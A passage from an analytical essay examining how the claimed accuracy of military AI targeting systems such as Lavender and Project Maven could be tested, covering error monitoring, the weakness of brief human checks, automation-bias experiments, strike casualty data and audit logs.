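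Lawmakers cited by CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said an initial version of the Pentagon's report had been with Central Command since April. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. It had apparently still not appeared by early December.

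A large database can become inaccurate even if each building in it rarely changes use. If 1 percent of buildings changed use every year, nearly 10 percent of the records would be wrong after ten years without updates, even though all of them were correct when entered. Checking a sample against the same database would find none of these errors.

### How an army could notice

The most obvious safeguard is to draw another sample. This helps, but a sample of 300 files is too small to detect modest drops in precision reliably. If precision had fallen from 90 to 82 percent, comparing two samples of 300 would show a statistically significant drop about four times in five. If it had fallen to 85 percent, the comparison would miss the drop more often than not. An army would do better to concentrate on names added to the list since the last test, because most of the errors added by a lower cut-off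 or a wider definition will be among them.

A running error chart uses a small daily sample instead of an occasional large one. Factories have used such charts for about a century. If checkers read 50 new files a day from a list with an error rate of 10 percent, they would expect five mistakes a day, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Checkers usually raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, which here means 12 or more mistakes. Chance alone would cause that only about once in 300 days.

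If the error rate rose to 18 percent, the daily count would reach 12 about one day in six, so the alarm would take roughly six days to sound on average. To detect smaller changes, the checkers need a running total. If they expect five mistakes a day, seven in one day looks like chance, but 70 in ten days almost certainly isn't.

Checking 50 files a day would take modest labor. Even at five hours a file, the longest vetting time reported by the Washington Post, it would take 250 hours a day, less than an hour for each of the 300 or so soldiers at Israel's target center. But if officers are attacking 200 people a day from the list, they would make 1,200 strikes in the six days before the alarm, and the higher error rate would add about 96 wrong targets. The checkers also need sound evidence about each person, which often arrives late in a war.

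An army should therefore watch for warning signs that don't depend on knowing who is a militant. Each day it can record the cut-off, the length of the list, the number of people who have changed phones or addresses, and the average age of the records behind a nomination. None of these is enough alone. In the invented population, doubling the rate of wrong flags would lengthen the list by only 10 percent, and a wave of militants quitting would not change its length. But a jump in the number of people with new addresses would have been obvious in Gaza in October 2023.

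Approvals should also expire. A commander could approve a model for two weeks, for example, and the approval would end sooner if anyone moved the cut-off, changed the definition or retrained the software, or if a large part of the population moved. Individual records need expiry dates as well. A building's classification could lapse unless an analyst had compared it with recent imagery in the past year. This rule would have taken the Minab school off the list until an analyst checked it.

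Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when an alarm sounds. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings about Iranian records worked and commanders went ahead anyway, so a warning that a hurried officer can dismiss is a weak protection. A stopping rule would send every name back to per-target review until a new sample passed, much as MIL-STD-1916 does with goods after a defect. If commanders can override the rule, they should record their name and a written reason each time.

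A stopping rule still lets officers attack people whose files they have read. They lose only the names that nobody has examined and that the test no longer covers. Militants who stay off the list during the checks may still kill people, which is why the rule should be settled before the fighting starts.

Repeat testing also depends on mistakes being reported to the people who can correct them. According to Cohen, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about Minab, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Cohen also reports that it hadn't asked for the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources disputed this.

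### The Pentagon's argument over testing

In 2026 the American military was moving toward testing new AI less before using it, and critics were asking who would test it afterwards. War on the Rocks describes an AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January, that created a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive testing requirements not set by statute. The strategy also required the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the 30-day rule. It called for reliable and controllable AI but named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it.

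The offices that might do the testing have shrunk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office, which had begun to write clearer testing procedures, also lost staff. The article says the department relies on vendors' benchmarks for evidence of quality. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, 60 percent against 84 percent for human analysts, date from 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether the software has since caught up.

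There are good reasons for speed, and the article itself calls removing the old barriers necessary. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and developers now update the leading models every few months, so a slow test may lead to approval of a version that has already been replaced. But the article objects that the Pentagon removed the barriers without building the capacity to test at the new pace. It also argues that haste can backfire because operators avoid tools they don't trust. At Minab, by contrast, officers reportedly trusted the software to do something its maker says it was never responsible for.

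The old approach of "test now, deploy forever" was weaker than the article suggests, even for narrow systems. According to the article, generative models have made it obsolete because they change constantly, while the narrower systems the Pentagon used for years do one task and stay fixed. But Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, was a narrow system with one task, and its precision could have collapsed even if no engineer had changed its code.

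The pace of use makes repeat testing more urgent. According to Project Maven, targeting has sped up to as many as 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour. At 1,000 an hour, an army that updated its error chart once a day would make 24,000 decisions between updates. It would have to sample hourly or stop using the model more readily. A test of the software before release, however strict, would not have caught the mistake at Minab, because the fault was in a record the software treated as correct. Tests have to cover the data that goes into a model as well as the model.

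## What a brief check of each target can still catch

By the officers' account, one check of each person survived the approval of Lavender. Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, an officer confirmed that the target was male. In a passage of Abraham's article that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source put this at about "20 seconds" per target and said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". Common Dreams quotes B. as saying that a person had to verify a target for "just a few seconds". The IDF denies that its analysts worked this way. (Whether so short a check could be lawful is a separate question.)

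### Which mistakes the male check finds

According to Wolf, who works from Abraham's report, officers assumed that the armed groups had no female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Whether the check catches such a mistake depends on what the officer looks at. If a militant gave his phone to his wife, an officer who listened to a recent call would notice, but one who only looked up the registered owner's sex would see a man and approve the target.

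Most of the errors that Abraham's sources described, such as phones that had changed hands and rescue workers who resembled militants, put the wrong men on the list. Nearly all of them would pass the check, and so would a boy, because the officer checks the target's sex but not his age.

Lavender looked for people who resembled known operatives, so its mistakes were probably mostly men. If they had been random residents of Gaza, about half would have been women, and the check would have caught those. Nobody has published the share of women among the mistakes. Among the errors in the sample, it could even have been zero, if someone had already removed the women before the checkers arrived at 90 percent accuracy.

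Software could also apply a rule this simple without an officer. In one of Wolf's examples, a person who shows nine signs of membership has a 90 percent chance of being a member, and learning that the person is a woman cuts the chance to 0.1 percent. If engineers had given Lavender everyone's sex, it could have dropped the women itself, leaving the officer nothing to check.

### What a second check does to the error rate

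Wolf uses "detection rate" for the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer finds and rejects. A reviewer will also reject some correct ones. If *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects, then:

share still wrong = *e*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))

For 1,000 nominations with 100 wrong, this gives:

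| What the reviewer does | Wrong names left | Correct names left | Share still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10 percent |
| Catches 5 percent of the errors and rejects no correct names | 95 | 900 | 9.5 percent |
| Catches half of the errors and rejects 5 percent of the correct names | 50 | 855 | 5.5 percent |
| Catches 80 percent and rejects 10 percent of the correct names | 20 | 810 | 2.4 percent |
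| Rejects every fifth name at random | 80 | 720 | 10 percent |

If five in every hundred wrong nominations were women, checking that each target is male would give a result like the second row. On a list of 37,000 with 3,700 errors, that check would leave 3,515 people wrongly listed, while a reviewer who caught half the errors would leave 1,850.

In the third row, the better reviewer rejects 95 names. Of these, 45 belong to real militants, who go back to fighting, and 50 belong to people whom the army would otherwise have attacked by mistake. A commander may think 45 escaped militants too many, but he can't weigh them against the 50 mistaken attacks avoided without knowing the detection rate.

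In the last row, the reviewer rejects 200 of the 1,000 names, but the list is no more accurate, because he rejects militants and others at the same rate. A large number of rejections therefore does not show that an army's review works.

Time was a constraint, though perhaps less of one than the 20 seconds implies. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At three minutes, the shortest vetting time the Washington Post reported, it takes 1,850 hours, or about six hours for each of the target center's 300 soldiers. At five hours, the longest, it takes more than 600 hours per soldier. In October 2023 the army could easily have spent a few minutes on each person, but it could not have fully researched every name without waiting weeks or nominating fewer people. Whether a few minutes would have helped depends on how the officer used them.

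### The same file, or something new

Wolf distinguishes two ways a reviewer can find a mistake. In a "human plausibility test", the reviewer looks at some of the data the software used and asks whether the result looks right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole calculation in wartime, so this test rests on judgment, or even on "gut feeling". The reviewer can also check a feature of the target that the software has not used. Wolf counts the male check as an example of this, and that check shows that new evidence can be nearly useless if it concerns the wrong thing.

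New evidence can, in principle, catch errors that a plausibility test cannot. Suppose that 70 of the 100 wrong nominations come from misleading records, such as those of a phone that changed hands, and the other 30 come from the software misreading accurate records. A reviewer who read the same files perfectly would catch the 30. He would still approve the other 70, however long he looked, because their files contain good grounds for suspicion, and 7.2 percent of the remaining list would be wrong. If he could also consult a source the software never had, and it exposed half of those 70, the share would fall to 3.7 percent.

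There may be no such source for a junior man the army has never tracked. If the reviewer approves every nomination he finds no evidence against, a new source protects only the people it covers.

Even a 20-second check could catch more errors if officers used it to look for the most common mistake, by checking whether the man now using the phone is the man named in the file. If this caught 40 of the 100 errors, 6.3 percent of the remaining list would still be wrong, compared with 9.5 percent after the male check.

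Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a US House bill on 17 July that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. That would have ruled out relying on a Lavender listing alone. But a non-AI source can fail to add new evidence. If an intercepted call raised a man's score, an officer who checked the score against that call would learn only that the software had used it. The outdated record that classified the school in Minab as a military site was also made by people. The bill would do more if it required evidence that the model had not used and that someone had recently confirmed.

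### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, may keep a reviewer from acting on useful evidence. Researchers have looked for this bias in several experiments with simulated decisions about force.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published one of the largest studies of overreliance on AI in 2024, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds and then ten scored ones, with either ten or seven seconds to look and part of the aircraft often hidden. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They found that overreliance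 varied with how much people knew about AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time, against 11.6 percent for the civilians. (The paper's descriptive statistics give 14 and 23 percent, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than either rate.) In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, the civilians followed wrong advice 9 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason.

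Another possibility is that the cadets resisted the algorithm mainly because they could see for themselves what the aircraft was. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. An analyst who knows a battalion commander's history is in a position similar to the cadets', while one with a few phone records and a stranger's name is more like the civilians.

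Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a harder task. Volunteers pretended to fly an armed drone after a reminder that their mistakes could kill children. They saw eight gray images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as enemies and half as allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteer answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

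| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Correct at first | 72.1 percent | 65.0 percent |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8 percent | 41.3 percent |

The online volunteers did worse than a coin toss, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. In both experiments, people who changed their answers had initially been less confident in them (about 50 out of 100) than people who kept theirs (about 66). Participants were also more reluctant to switch from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, so they were taking the simulated killing seriously.

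*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, found more skepticism. Participants received advice on military dilemmas from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people seldom describe their own obedience as blind. The participants were also making moral judgments rather than identifying people, and one skeptic still allowed that the system probably had "some decent informational backing". An analyst who distrusts a computer's moral judgment may well still trust its phone records.

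### From volunteers to analysts

None of these experiments can be used to estimate a detection rate for Israeli intelligence officers. The researchers tested memory and eyesight for a few seconds at a time, with no lives at stake. An analyst has training, may know the district, and can sometimes put a file aside and ask for more information. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Even the cadets were students who took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit.

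In other ways the volunteers had an easier job. Nobody shouted at them for more targets, and they hadn't worked through a night. More importantly, they had to commit to an answer before the machine gave its own. Holbrook and colleagues mention a related safeguard, making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, and cite research in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. An officer with a Lavender list starts from the machine's answer, so he never forms an opinion of his own that the software could contradict.

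The experimental advisers were also much less accurate than Lavender supposedly was. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance, and about half of the recommendations in the aircraft test were wrong. Following such advice is a mistake, but following a source that is right nine times in ten may be reasonable for someone with no better information. A high rate of approval therefore doesn't by itself prove automation bias.

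### What a quoted accuracy figure does to a reviewer

None of the experiments described here tested how people respond when told that an adviser is "90 percent accurate." The nearest evidence is from the aircraft test, which described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time with the advisers described as well tested and 4.6 percent of the time with the others. The difference had little effect on the comparison group of young civilians, but people in the full survey of 9,000 switched more often when the adviser was strongly endorsed.

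The cadets gave extra trust to advisers described as well tested, though the researchers had made those advisers right no more often than the others. Kahn and colleagues read this response as good calibration, since officers ought to trust a tested system more. That habit is reasonable when the testing is sound, but when the test is flawed, for example because the checkers judged the model by its own evidence, it carries the flaw into every later review.

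Seeing a model be accurate seems to affect reviewers the same way as being told it is accurate. A reviewer who has seen nine good nominations in a row doesn't expect the tenth to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Reviewers also have an arithmetical reason to defer to the model. Suppose a reviewer's brief impression of a file is right 70 percent of the time, for militants and for others. Out of 1,000 nominations, he will doubt 270 of the 900 militants and 70 of the 100 others, so 79 percent of the files he doubts belong to militants. If he believes the 90 percent figure, he should conclude that his doubts are usually mistaken. After being overruled a few times he may stop raising them, even though they cover 70 of the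 100 people who shouldn't be there.

A brief check is much more useful for deciding which files need a longer review than for deciding whom to attack. If the reviewer doesn't have to approve or reject each target on the spot, he can send the doubtful files to someone with more time. At five hours each, reviewing those 340 files would take 1,700 hours, compared with 5,000 for all 1,000. If the longer review settled every case correctly, 30 errors would remain among the 930 approved names, or 3.2 percent.

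### Analysts within a wider process

Defenders of the military reply that all of this examines one step in isolation. Wolf notes that Israel is among those who argue for looking at the whole targeting process, in which they say officers verify targets as they would without AI. Some evidence supports this argument. Kingsley's sources described units that would not confirm a man until they had overheard him discuss his own role, and those units must have rejected some nominations.

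Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote citing the Washington Post that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But the Post also reported a soldier's account that units sometimes attacked without corroboration. And if commanders accepted a confidence level and officers attacked whoever met it, they were relying on approval of the model rather than review of each target.

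Later stages of review add protection only if they recheck the nomination itself using different information. A review of collateral damage does not do this. If two reviewers each catch half of 100 errors, 25 remain if their catches are independent, but 50 remain if the same misleading records lead both to miss the same errors. There is no published count of how many nominations Israeli analysts rejected, or of how many of those rejections were right.

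More human judgment is not always safer. Kahn and colleagues recall the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. But a reviewer of nominations can only take names off a list, so his worst mistake is to let a militant go.

Speed may matter more than any of this. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the tempo widely cited for the American war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes one decision is made at a time. If 50 officers worked in parallel, each could spend 72 minutes on a target, so the time available depends on the number of qualified reviewers as well as the tempo. The article proposes having AI argue against each recommendation as a permanent "red team", which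 could make a plausibility test faster and more thorough. It would not remove the limit on such tests, because a program that reads the same wrong record has nothing to show that the record is wrong.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that having an approval button does not show that a person is in control.

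Her point is relevant to the July bill, which would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI. An officer who confirms that a target is male has given approval in the ordinary sense. Most of the bill's protection would therefore have to come from its separate requirement for a non-AI source.

An army that disagrees with her could test its reviewers by adding the files of 100 people it knows are not militants to the ordinary queue, counting how many the officers reject, and removing all of the files before they reach a commander. If the officers rejected 50, the true detection rate would probably be between 40 and 60 percent. If they rejected five, the army would know that its review was catching very few mistaken targets.

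## Testing the claimed accuracy against the results of strikes

If an army found out who died in each of its strikes, it could measure a model's precision directly by counting how many of the people it attacked because the model nominated them were militants. Outsiders almost never have this information. They usually have a total number of dead and an estimate of how many were civilians, but they don't know how the army chose its targets.

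### Why a death toll doesn't give the error rate

A strike can kill a civilian because the model nominated the wrong person or because a bystander was near the target, and a civilian death toll includes both. In the earlier example of 100 strikes, each killing its target and 15 bystanders, 1,510 civilians died at 90 percent precision. If precision fell to 80 percent, twice as many targets would be misidentified, but the toll would rise only to 1,520. If precision stayed at 90 percent and each strike killed 20 bystanders, the toll would rise to 2,010.

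The death toll therefore depends much more on how many bystanders an army is willing to kill than on the accuracy of its list. Two armies could use the same model, with the same precision, and kill very different numbers of civilians. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, treats the number of casualties that the IDF accepted for each mid-ranking target as a question of policy as much as technology.

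The people a strike kills may also differ from the people on the list. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90 percent right, but half of the militants are away fighting and everyone listed by mistake is at home. An army that bombs men at home would attack 450 militants and 100 others, so only 82 percent of its targets would be militants. That figure would be accurate for the strikes but would underestimate the precision of the list.

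### Militants by default

Even a careful count depends on how officers recorded the dead. If they record every man they kill from a list as a militant, the list will appear 100 percent accurate in their records, however many mistakes it contained.

According to +972 Magazine, an Israeli battalion in Rafah, Gaza, killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as "terrorists", although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source who accompanied forces on the ground said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." Most of these cases involved ground troops and not Lavender, but an army that labels the people it kills this way can't use those labels to check a model's accuracy.

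The American military has also given accounts of its strikes that others dispute. In October 2017, a drone fired at a suspected al-Shabaab vehicle in Somalia. According to Just Security, the first strike missed and killed two civilians, and a second destroyed the vehicle. US Africa Command, which runs American operations there, said that everyone killed or injured was a member or affiliate of al-Shabaab. By February 2020, the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in one strike in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars thought the number of civilian deaths could be as high as roughly 140.

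Monitors can overcount civilians, because they depend heavily on local reports and a family may have good reasons to hide a dead man's membership of an armed group. But when an estimate is 70 times the official one, the gap is too large to attribute to such errors alone without looking at individual cases.

### Project Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used Airwars' records to examine what happened after the American military introduced AI in Somalia. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's book, Project Maven's computer vision, which looks for people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian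 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures (the deaths per strike are calculated from them):

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the higher toll per strike accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before and 32 of 153 did afterwards, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in four even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

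Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, and he says other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

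The most obvious other factor is a change in the rules for strikes. The Intercept (2019) dates it to March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026), a column for Semafor, adds that the new rules moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower-ranking officers. Looser rules would probably produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without AI. The change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules.

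Shabibi also mentions the growing use of private contractors. In an article carried by the Mail & Guardian, a drone pilot who served in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control" in the vetting of strikes, unlike in his experience with Special Forces in Afghanistan. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate detector would have sent its targets through a careless vetting process.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. According to Bot Mutiny's account, Palantir gave no figures for Somalia in its reply, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

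Manson reports that the earliest Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there.

Even an accurate detector can lead to the wrong strike. Shabibi describes an attack in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly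 but the attack was still a mistake.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military could do this, but outsiders can't, because the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified.

### The Israeli list of the dead

Israel has a more precise record of the militants it killed. The intelligence database of 47,653 names that +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian revealed in August 2025 also recorded which of those people the army believed were dead. In May 2025 it listed about 8,900, of whom 7,330 were certain and 1,570 "probably dead". At the time, Gaza's Health Ministry counted 53,000 deaths, without separating civilians from militants. If all 8,900 are in that total, about 83 percent of the dead were civilians, or 86 percent if only the certain deaths count.

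The army confirmed that the database exists. When it first replied to the journalists about the number of militants killed, it did not dispute their findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect, but did not explain why or give other figures.

Earlier official figures were much higher. The army claimed 17,000 dead militants in August 2024 and 14,000 two months later, and in January 2025 the outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said 20,000. Intelligence sources attributed some of these claims to an older count by the Southern Command, which had no list of names and relied largely on commanders' reports. The newer database is a better source for the people it covers because it has separate evidence for each death it lists as certain.

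However, the 83 percent may be too high or too low. The database leaves out militants whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without formally belonging to either group. But studies suggest the Health Ministry has missed many deaths, and if most of those were civilians, the civilian share would be higher.

It is tempting to conclude that a model said to be 90 percent accurate can't have been, if only 17 percent of the dead were militants. But the two figures can be consistent. If every death came from a strike on a person the model had nominated, and every strike killed that person, then:

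precision = militants' share of the dead × (1 + bystanders killed per strike)

With militants at 16.8 percent of the dead, this gives:

| Bystanders killed per strike | Precision implied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 84 percent |
| 4.4 | 91 percent |

The same toll is therefore consistent with a terrible model or a very good one, depending on how many bystanders died in each strike. The estimate of precision also depends on how many of the dead were militants. With Halevi's count of 20,000 militants among the same 53,000 deaths, 90 percent precision would fit the toll if each strike killed only about 1.4 bystanders on average.

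The assumptions behind the formula are also false. Israeli troops killed many people in ground fighting, aircraft hit buildings that officers had not chosen because of a person inside, and some strikes on houses missed their targets. If a strike killed one militant and 15 civilians, the lower of the reported limits for a junior militant, militants would be 6 percent of its dead even with perfect precision. Militants made up about 17 percent of the dead overall, so many of the deaths must have come from other kinds of attack or from strikes that killed fewer bystanders.

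The database is also poorly suited to this test. It records which known militants died, but nobody has reported that it records whether Lavender nominated them, or that it lists the people Lavender nominated by mistake. The journalists obtained only totals, without names. Even the army would need to combine the database with a list of Lavender's nominations and a record of whom the army had attacked.

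If, for example, the army had killed 5,000 people from Lavender's lists and 3,500 of them appeared in the database of militants, at least 70 percent of those nominations would have been right, provided that the database's entries were correct. The other 1,500 would need individual investigation, because some of them could be fighters the database had missed. This comparison would be worth much less if analysts had used Lavender to help compile the database.

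### The records an investigator would need

To separate wrong nominations from bystander deaths, an investigator needs a log that follows each person from the model to the aftermath of the strike under one case number:

| Stage | What the log should hold | What an investigator could then work out |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Name, date, score, cut-off, model version and the evidence used | Whether the model proposed the target, and under which settings |
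| Review | Reviewer, time spent, sources consulted, decision and reason | How often reviewers caught mistakes, and how |
| Strike | Intended target, location, expected civilian deaths and approving commander | Whether the army hit the person it meant to hit |
| Aftermath | Who died, the evidence about each person, and who investigated | Precision and bystander deaths, as separate figures |

The log must include the names that reviewers rejected. Without them, nobody can calculate a detection rate, and a unit that rejected half of its nominations would look the same as one that approved everything. Officers should not be able to alter an entry after a strike, but they could add corrections with a date and a name.

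The American strikes of February 2024 show what happens without such a log. In one night, American aircraft carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, one of them killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had gone outside after hearing a noise in the sky and was standing beside a car that the missile destroyed. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets, which Airwars calls the American military's first such public declaration about individual strikes. But Press.lv reports that the military could not say whether the strike that killed al-Rawi had used AI, and when The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) investigated with Airwars, Central Command said that it "did not know".

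The official count of the dead was also unsettled. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* cites a report from late 2024 that found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, while Airwars says the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty in a later review. Even a settled count would not show whether Maven had made a mistake, because Al-Rawi may have been a bystander next to a target that the software had correctly identified.

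The aftermath of a strike is the hardest part of the log to fill, because an army can seldom send investigators to a house it has just bombed in enemy territory. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence officers could listen to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check for junior men nominated with AI, to save time, and that officers sometimes didn't know whether the target was dead. If so, the army gave up its best chance of finding out how often Lavender was wrong.

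Partial findings can leave a model's precision very uncertain. Suppose an army kills 1,000 nominated people and later establishes the status of 400, finding 300 militants and 100 others. The precision could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, because the status of the other 600 is unknown. If the army had chosen those 400 cases at random and resolved every one, the range would shrink to about 71 to 79 percent. A few hundred thorough investigations of randomly chosen strikes would therefore be more useful than thousands of brief ones, or than investigations only of strikes that draw complaints.

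The log should also record unresolved cases as unresolved. In October 2026, Africa Command said it had not established that American strikes caused 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, in November 2025. Its standard requires a link to be more likely than not, and the evidence fell short. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area but did not specify whether it had interviewed witnesses. A UN-led network recorded 12 civilian deaths there over three days, but in a mixture of ground fighting and airstrikes, so the command's doubt may be justified. An analyst would still be wrong to log the case as "no civilians harmed."

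### Whether the Pentagon can supply them

The American military's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan was meant to improve how the military tracks, investigates and reduces harm to civilians. It was not designed to audit AI, but its investigators and data could have supplied the strike results needed to test a model's claimed accuracy.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), published on 13 May, assessed how effectively the Pentagon had carried out the plan. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found that the Pentagon had made progress until early 2025, including a steering committee and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After February 2025, the acting under secretary of defense for policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes. Defense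 Secretary Pete Hegseth did not announce a decision on them, but officials effectively began shutting down parts of the program.

According to The Intercept (2026), the inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. This makes it harder to audit a model. On the day the report came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database was one of the tools that could have helped.

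Critics disagree about how candid the inspector general was. A former chief of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence called the report a "whitewash" that played down the destruction of the program. Just Security notes concerns about the office's political independence, but says the report reveals violations of the Pentagon's own policy and of federal law. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made the same charge to the Army's leadership. If the office did hold back, the program is in a worse state than its report suggests.

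The Pentagon can still investigate when it chooses to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes how the U.S. accepted, in an official report to Congress in August 2026, that two of its attacks in Yemen the previous year had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had documented that campaign strike by strike. But even an honest count of dead civilians is not enough to calculate a model's precision. The Pentagon would also have to record which targets the model had proposed and whether the intended people were militants.

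Outsiders are getting less information about US strikes in Somalia as the bombing increases. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), an article on Antiwar.com, reports that Africa Command had counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments for its strikes in 2025, and told reporters that the pause was temporary while it finalized its policy. Anyone repeating Shabibi's comparison for these strikes could use the command's count of attacks but would need casualty figures from other sources.

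## Whether testing the model satisfies the legal duty to verify each target

The law requires the officer who approves an attack to verify the target before anyone fires, so strike results come too late to help him. If an army has already tested the model that proposed the target, it could argue that the test satisfies this requirement.

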